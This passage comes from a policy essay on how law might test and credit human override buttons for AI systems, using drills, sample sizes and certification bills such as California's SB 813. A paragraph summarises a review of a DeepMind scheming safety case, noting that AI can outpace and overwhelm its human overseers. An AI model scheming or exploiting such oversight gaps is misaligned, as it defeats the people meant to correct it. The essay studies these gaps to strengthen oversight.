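*How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), a paper by BMW researchers, calculates that to show at least 85 percent of drivers could cope, a carmaker needs about 20 participants if nobody fails, 30 if one person does, and 40 if two do. The paper warns against adding ten people after a disappointing result, because a company that can keep extending a test has extra chances to pass. It also criticizes an NHTSA guideline on distraction that accepts 21 successes out of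 24. Although 87.5 percent of that sample succeeds, the result probably supports a claim of only about 70 percent for drivers in general.

Under these standards, the testers of Claude Code would have received no credit, because most of them approved the dangerous command. Even if all 20 caseworkers in a test paused the benefits system, the result would support a claim of only an 86 percent success rate, and only for the kind of error they had faced.

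A driverless car has no driver to test, so *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging how reliably the car can hand control to a backup system and reach a safe state in time. It would compare what the backup is designed to achieve with what tests show it can achieve in a particular place. For example, a truck designed to pull onto the shoulder can't do so if the shoulder is blocked. This resembles the difference between nominal and effective controllability. Half of the paper's six writers work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, and the paper reports no results for a real vehicle.

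### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Some AI researchers have adopted the idea of layers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), for example, treats human oversight as one part of a safety system that also includes managers, organizations and regulators. The engineers' numbers are harder to apply to AI than their general approach.

Layer-of-protection analysis needs failure rates. Engineers can often estimate how many valves and pumps will fail in a year because plants have used similar ones for decades. Nobody has comparable records for pause buttons on AI systems, or for the people who are supposed to press them. A regulator could borrow the figure of one failure in ten for a caseworker, but that figure is for trained operators with a clear alarm and enough time to respond, and the benefits office had no such alarm.

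ISO 26262 also covers only harm caused by faults. BSI, the British standards body, points out that the standard assumes a system carries no risk as long as it works correctly. The benefits system had no fault in this sense, since it correctly applied the legal limit to wrong payroll data. Carmakers have had to go beyond the standard for similar reasons. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety process behind BMW's first level 3 system, which covered performance limits and gaps in the specification as well as faults.

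AI can also undermine the independence that makes several layers of protection better than one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines an argument by Google DeepMind that relied partly on human oversight. The reviewers objected that AI systems can work faster and at greater scale than human staff, produce more than people can review, and make the same mistake in many places at once. If a faulty update affects every benefits office in a country, caseworkers everywhere may have to deal with the same problem at the same time. An overseer who relies on the system's own explanation of its decision is also less independent than an operator who has a separate gauge.

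Software updates cause perhaps the greatest difficulty. A valve that passed its test in January is usually the same valve in June, apart from wear. An AI system may have a new model by June, with different errors and different explanations on the caseworkers' screens, so the January test would be weak evidence of how well caseworkers catch the new errors. The machinery regulation requires manufacturers to keep a log of safety software versions for five years, which helps investigators find out what changed but doesn't show whether an old test still applies.

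If a supplier kept the pause function in a small, separate program that rarely changes, tests of whether the button stops the cut-offs would stay valid for longer. But tests of whether caseworkers notice a problem would still go out of date whenever an update changed the system's mistakes or what appeared on the screen.

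## Rules that test whether an override works

The sample rule protects any company whose system has an override button, even if nobody is ready to use it. A lawmaker could instead ask for evidence that the override works, or give companies less protection. The table gives five possible replacements, with a line of draft text for each.

| Replacement | Draft text | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|
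| No presumption | "A court may consider an override as evidence, but shall not presume from it that a company met any duty." | The claimant proves a breach in the ordinary way |
| Presumption limited to oversight | "If an authorized human can interrupt a system, courts shall presume that it meets the duty of human oversight, and no other duty." | The company proves that the override exists; the claimant can rebut the presumption on oversight and faces none on other duties |
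| Presumption earned by drills | "Courts shall presume adequate oversight if the overseers passed the regulator's drills within the past year, unless evidence shows otherwise." | The company proves its results; the claimant must then show that oversight was inadequate all the same |
| Capped credit | "A company that passes the drills may halve its routine file audits, but shall perform every other duty in full." | The company proves its results to the regulator; nothing changes in court |
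| Certification | "Courts shall presume reasonable care if a licensed verifier had certified the system at the time of the harm, unless evidence shows otherwise." | The company proves that it had a certificate; the claimant must show a lack of care |

### What a firm would build under each rule

Without a presumption of compliance, the benefits software firm would build an effective override only if courts could usually tell it from a nominal one. Otherwise, the firm might just install an override button and hire experts to defend it after something goes wrong.

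The firm could also earn the limited presumption with only an override button. But it would still have to guard against bad payroll data, because the presumption would not cover the duty to check data. The firm might argue that faulty payroll files are unavoidable and that the caseworkers were there to catch them, which would recast a failure to check data as a failure of oversight. The statute should therefore state that one event can breach several duties. The EU's presumption for harmonized standards has a similar limit, though a company must follow a whole standard to earn it.

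If the presumption had to be earned through drills, the firm would have a reason to pay for a better display and for training, because caseworkers who had only an override button would probably fail. The office might put its best caseworkers on duty for the drills, or run many drills and report only the good results. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose the dates and the errors itself, and count every drill it started.

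Capped credit gives the firm a weaker incentive to build an effective override, because doing so is worthwhile only if the saved audits cover the extra cost. But the office keeps auditing some files, so it might still find an error that the caseworkers miss. Chemical engineers cap the credit for an operator's response for much the same reason. A firm could cheat by proposing an unnecessarily large audit program and then halving it, so the statute should fix the starting number of audits.

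A cap also limits the damage from a bad test. Suppose the credit is a discount on sanctions, and the test is so poor that a plain button earns the full discount *d*. In the worked example with reliable courts, the effective override costs 9 more to build and saves 13.5 in expected sanctions, in units of $100,000. The firm still builds it as long as:

13.5 × (1 − *d*) > 9, so *d* < 1/3

A discount of one-quarter would leave the firm's choice unchanged even if every button qualified.

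With certification, the firm would build whatever the verifier checks. If several verifiers compete for its business, it could hire the most lenient one.

### Why checklists and experiments are both hard to use

Langer and colleagues compare two ways to check human oversight: a checklist for auditors, and an experiment that measures whether overseers catch errors.

A checklist requires few resources, but nobody can write a complete one. An auditor might ask whether the caseworkers received training, then what it covered, what skills they had beforehand, and how long a shift may last, with no natural place to stop. Some items also concern states of mind. The AI Act calls for overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but an office can document only that it told them about the bias. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often auditors should repeat the check, or whether signs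 of a problem should trigger a new one.

Experiments avoid some of these problems, but they need a right answer to compare people's decisions with. In the benefits office, a family's payslips provide one. If the system ranks job applicants, the researchers must first decide which rankings are unfair, and common definitions of fairness can conflict. Researchers also need to test different skills for different tasks, since supervising a self-driving car takes sustained attention, while reviewing hiring decisions may take training in ethical reasoning. It may take many studies to reliably answer a general question, such as which kind of explanation helps overseers most.

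The paper suggests combining the two methods, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist gives an unclear result. This would save money, but it could miss the benefits office, which might clearly pass the checklist because it has a button, training certificates and a written procedure. A better combination might use the checklist to reject offices that obviously fail, then test a random sample of the rest. The paper reports no trial of either method, so it can't show how often offices with good checklist results have poor oversight.

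Manheim and Homewood accept that a person who approves a computer's decisions can provide real control, but only with deliberate design and a substantive argument that the system as built achieves its purpose. A regulator could require that argument first, then aim the drills at its weakest assumption. If the benefits office argued that its caseworkers would notice an unusual nightly total, the regulator could plant an error that cuts off the wrong twenty families and leaves the total unchanged.

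### A drill in the benefits office

Suppose the regulator runs a drill on a random night without telling the caseworkers or their managers. Only one person in the payments department knows, and that person makes sure no family loses money because of it. The regulator then slips a payroll file with a known error into the night's real work.

Timing starts when the first wrong cut-off would have taken effect and stops when the system is in a safe state, which may be some time after a caseworker presses pause. If the pause leaves only half of the records updated, someone has to repair them before the system counts as safe. The regulator sets the time limit in advance, based on how quickly families would suffer serious harm.

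Next, the regulator checks that the stop reached every running copy. It sends a harmless marked case to each server on the supplier's list, including the backup. If any server processes the case, the stop has failed. The regulator repeats the test an hour later, in case a server has restarted by itself. It also compares the list with the payment records, since the supplier may have forgotten a server.

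On some nights, the test should include no planted error. A caseworker who pauses the system every night would stop every bad file but also delay every correct decision, so the regulator has to count false alarms as well as misses.

The regulator can also test people who review individual decisions. As in the Claude Code study, it can mix wrong decisions into their ordinary work and record how many they correct and how many right decisions they change to wrong ones.

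An override that works in a test may fail under a heavier workload. If each caseworker reviews 60 cases an hour during the test but 120 an hour in an ordinary week, the test shows what they can do with a minute per case, when they normally have thirty seconds. The regulator should therefore record the workload during the test, and the presumption of compliance should hold only while the office's workload stays at or below that level.

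Finally, the office has to repeat the drills after each material update. An update is material if it could change the system's errors, what the caseworkers see, or how the stop works. A supplier might divide a large update into several small ones and call each one minor, so the regulator should consider all changes since the last test together.

### How many drills a test needs

An override must pass 299 drills in a row to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it works at least 99 percent of the time, according to the formula engineers use for tests without failures. A test that allows one failure requires 473 drills, and one that allows two requires 628, provided that the regulator sets the number of drills and permitted failures in advance.

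Few offices could run 299 drills. At one a week, they would take almost six years. If the supplier released a material update every three months, the office would have time for about 13 drills on each version, and 13 successes support a claim of only 79 percent reliability. The test would also reject many good overrides. One that works 99.5 percent of the time would have only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 drills without a failure.

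Offices with the same software could pool their results. A hundred offices running three drills each would provide 300 results, but these would measure only how the average office performs. An office whose caseworkers stopped only half of the errors would still pass all three of its own drills one time in eight. Each office could get a larger sample more easily by planting errors in everyday reviews. But if the same three caseworkers reviewed all 300 planted errors, the results would be good evidence of how those three perform and very little evidence of how their replacements would.

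A much smaller test can change what a firm builds. In the earlier example, courts can barely tell the two overrides apart, so the firm builds the nominal one at a total cost of 16. Suppose a test costs 2 and protects any firm that passes, and that the effective override works in 95 percent of drills and the nominal one in 50 percent.

| Test | Effective override passes | Nominal override passes | Firm's total cost with the effective override |
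|---|---|---|---|
| 5 drills, no failures allowed | 77% | 3% | 14.7 |
| 10 drills, no failures allowed | 60% | 0.1% | 16.8 |
| 10 drills, one failure allowed | 91% | 1% | 13.0 |

The five-drill test makes an effective override cheaper for the firm than a nominal one. If the test instead requires ten drills with no failures, effective overrides fail it so often that the firm goes back to building a nominal one. Allowing one failure in the ten drills solves this problem. But passing nine of ten drills supports a claim of only about 60 percent reliability, so the law should not treat a pass as proof that the system is safe. A short test fits better with capped credit or an easily rebutted presumption than with a conclusive safe harbor.

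### Certification in California and elsewhere

The legal benefit of certification under California's SB 813 changed considerably as the bill moved through the legislature. Under State Senator Jerry McNerney's March 2025 version, the attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI systems. If a certified system injured someone, the certificate would have been an affirmative defense to any claim except intentional misconduct.

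In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for lawmakers, the California Senate Judiciary Committee called this "near total immunity". It imagined a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Companies would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because they could not be guilty of intentional misconduct over dangers they didn't know about.

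The committee also expected a "check-the-box" approach to safety, and expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, believed that only a handful of organizations, including itself, could qualify as certifiers.

McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care, which a claimant could overcome with contrary evidence that the court accepted. The bill stalled that year, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that a new version would offer companies a different kind of legal protection. The law that took shape in 2026 offers very little. As reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it makes an audit under a recognized standard "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. Courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety practices, as the Consumer Attorneys of California had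 pointed out in 2025, so California has ended up close to the rule with no presumption.

The law doesn't require any company to have an audit. A state agency has until January 1, 2028 to set the requirements for certifiers, which the law now calls "independent verification organizations". They may charge the companies they assess, but the payment can't depend on the result. A company can still hire a more lenient verifier next time.

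*H. B. No. 628*, a bill in the Ohio General Assembly, would give verified systems much stronger protection by creating a presumption against liability for personal injury or property damage. To rebut it, a claimant would need clear and convincing evidence that the company did something on a fixed list, such as acting recklessly or concealing a known weakness from the verifier, and that this caused the injury. The list does not include ordinary carelessness. In the earlier example, the firm built an effective override only if claimants could defeat the presumption more than two-thirds of the time, and claimants are unlikely to meet Ohio's standard that often. However, the presumption covers only risks that the verifier was licensed to check and did check, so a cybersecurity certificate would not help a company whose system gave dangerous medical advice.

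The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers of advanced AI to hire a licensed verifier to assess how well they control catastrophic risks and to report at least every six months. The bill would also protect verifiers from lawsuits over such catastrophes, except where their willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. That might encourage more organizations to become verifiers, but it would remove one reason for them to be careful.

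None of these measures is specifically about overrides, though a verifier could include drills in its assessment.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Sets up voluntary verification; courts may consider an audit | Became law on September 9, 2026 |
| Ohio H.B. 628 | Would create a strong presumption for verified systems | Three committee hearings in March 2026; no vote listed by September |
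| FRONTIER Act (US) | Would require the largest developers to hire verifiers | Introduced on July 23, 2026; in committee as of September |
| Virginia SB 384 and HB 797 | Direct a state commission to study verification | Signed in April 2026 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Sets up a voluntary pilot program | Passed by the legislature in spring 2026 |
| Minnesota SF 4636 | Would license verifiers | Proposed in 2026 |

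The California law takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* page lists the Ohio hearings, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tracks the federal bill. The details for Virginia and Connecticut come from Fathom (2026), which promotes these laws. The Minnesota bill is on the Minnesota Legislature's website.

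### What should end the presumption

A company that earns a presumption through drills should be able to lose it, most clearly by failing a test. If the benefits office fails the regulator's test, the presumption should stop at once and return only when the office has fixed the problem and passed again. A failure in the office's own practice drills should not count, because managers who feared the result would stop practicing. But if practice reveals a serious weakness, the office should have to report and repair it.

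It is harder to decide how an incident should affect the presumption. If any harm ended the presumption in the case about that harm, the presumption would never protect anyone, since people sue only when something has gone wrong. But if harm made no difference, the office could rely on its test results even after leaving an error unnoticed for four days. One solution is to ask whether the override performed as it had in the drills. If caseworkers usually stopped planted errors within an hour but took four days to stop a real one, the mother who lost her benefits should be able to use that difference to rebut the presumption. The office would lose the presumption for later harms until it had found the cause and passed another test.

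Under Ohio's bill, the presumption depends on whether the system was verified when the injury happened. If the verifier withdraws its approval on Monday because of an accident on Friday, the person injured on Friday still has to overcome the presumption.

Evidence of rubber-stamping should also end the presumption. A low override rate should count as evidence only if caseworkers also approved errors planted to test them or, like Cigna's doctors, confirmed cases faster than anyone could read them. The office holds the records that would show this, so the statute should require it to keep them and give claimants access.

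Even without any sign of trouble, the presumption should expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, or at the next material update if that comes sooner. The company then has to arrange a new test, so the regulator doesn't have to discover that the old one is out of date. The FRONTIER Act adds a useful safeguard between regular assessments by requiring a verifier to report within seven days if it decides an earlier favorable finding no longer holds.

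Clear conditions for losing a presumption also help companies, because they know what to avoid. Similarly, executives now know which changes to a trading plan start a new waiting period.

### Objections to testing

**Small firms may not be able to afford the drills.** Langer and colleagues note that small businesses often lack a compliance department, and drills need people who know how to design them. A supplier could reduce the cost by testing the display and the stop once for all its customers, so that each office would only have to test its own staff. A firm that still couldn't afford the drills could do without the presumption and defend itself in the ordinary way, but cautious customers might refuse to buy from a firm that had not passed. A public testing service with lower fees for small firms would help, though taxpayers would have to pay for it.

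**People may train for the drill.** Caseworkers who have seen three doubled payroll files may learn to spot only that error. The regulator can vary the errors and hold some types back for later tests. If the errors are varied enough, preparing for the test is much the same as preparing for the job. But the regulator can plant only errors that somebody has thought of. Boeing's simulator tests left out the warnings that accompanied a real sensor fault, and test designers in other fields will make similar omissions.

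**Stopping the system could hurt the people who depend on it.** A hospital can't switch off its medication software without warning just to test the override. It could run most drills on a separate copy and test the real stop once a year, with extra staff ready to work by hand. If even this is too dangerous, the hospital couldn't safely stop the system in an emergency either. It should then get no credit for the stop button and should rely on other protections, such as limits on the doses the software can recommend.

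**Regulators may lack the skill to judge the results.** Objecting to two versions of SB 813, the California Chamber of Commerce argued first that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise, and later that no seven-member commission could understand every field that uses AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes business groups that called AI auditing "virtually non-existent". It also lists several earlier California bills that had once required outside audits, none of which had become law with that requirement. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to.

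Testing an override is easier than judging whether an AI model is safe in general. The regulator has to count missed errors and false alarms and measure the time taken, and experienced caseworkers can help it design realistic mistakes. If it relies on outside verifiers, it should repeat some of their tests. The FRONTIER Act would allow officials to order a new assessment to check an earlier one. New York City's experience with its hiring law suggests these checks are worth paying for, since state auditors found many potential problems the city had missed.

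**A crude presumption may be better than a good standard that nobody enforces.** An override button is better than none, and a regulator with a small staff can check for one in minutes. But companies have little reason to seek a presumption of compliance with a standard that nobody enforces, just as internet providers have less need of copyright's safe harbor since the Supreme Court ruled for Cox.

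The argument is strongest where companies face a real but unpredictable risk of liability and few have built an override yet. In those conditions, lawmakers could presume a company compliant for two or three years if it had a plain override button and recorded every alert and response. When the presumption expired, regulators would have evidence for designing the drills, and companies would have had time to prepare for them.
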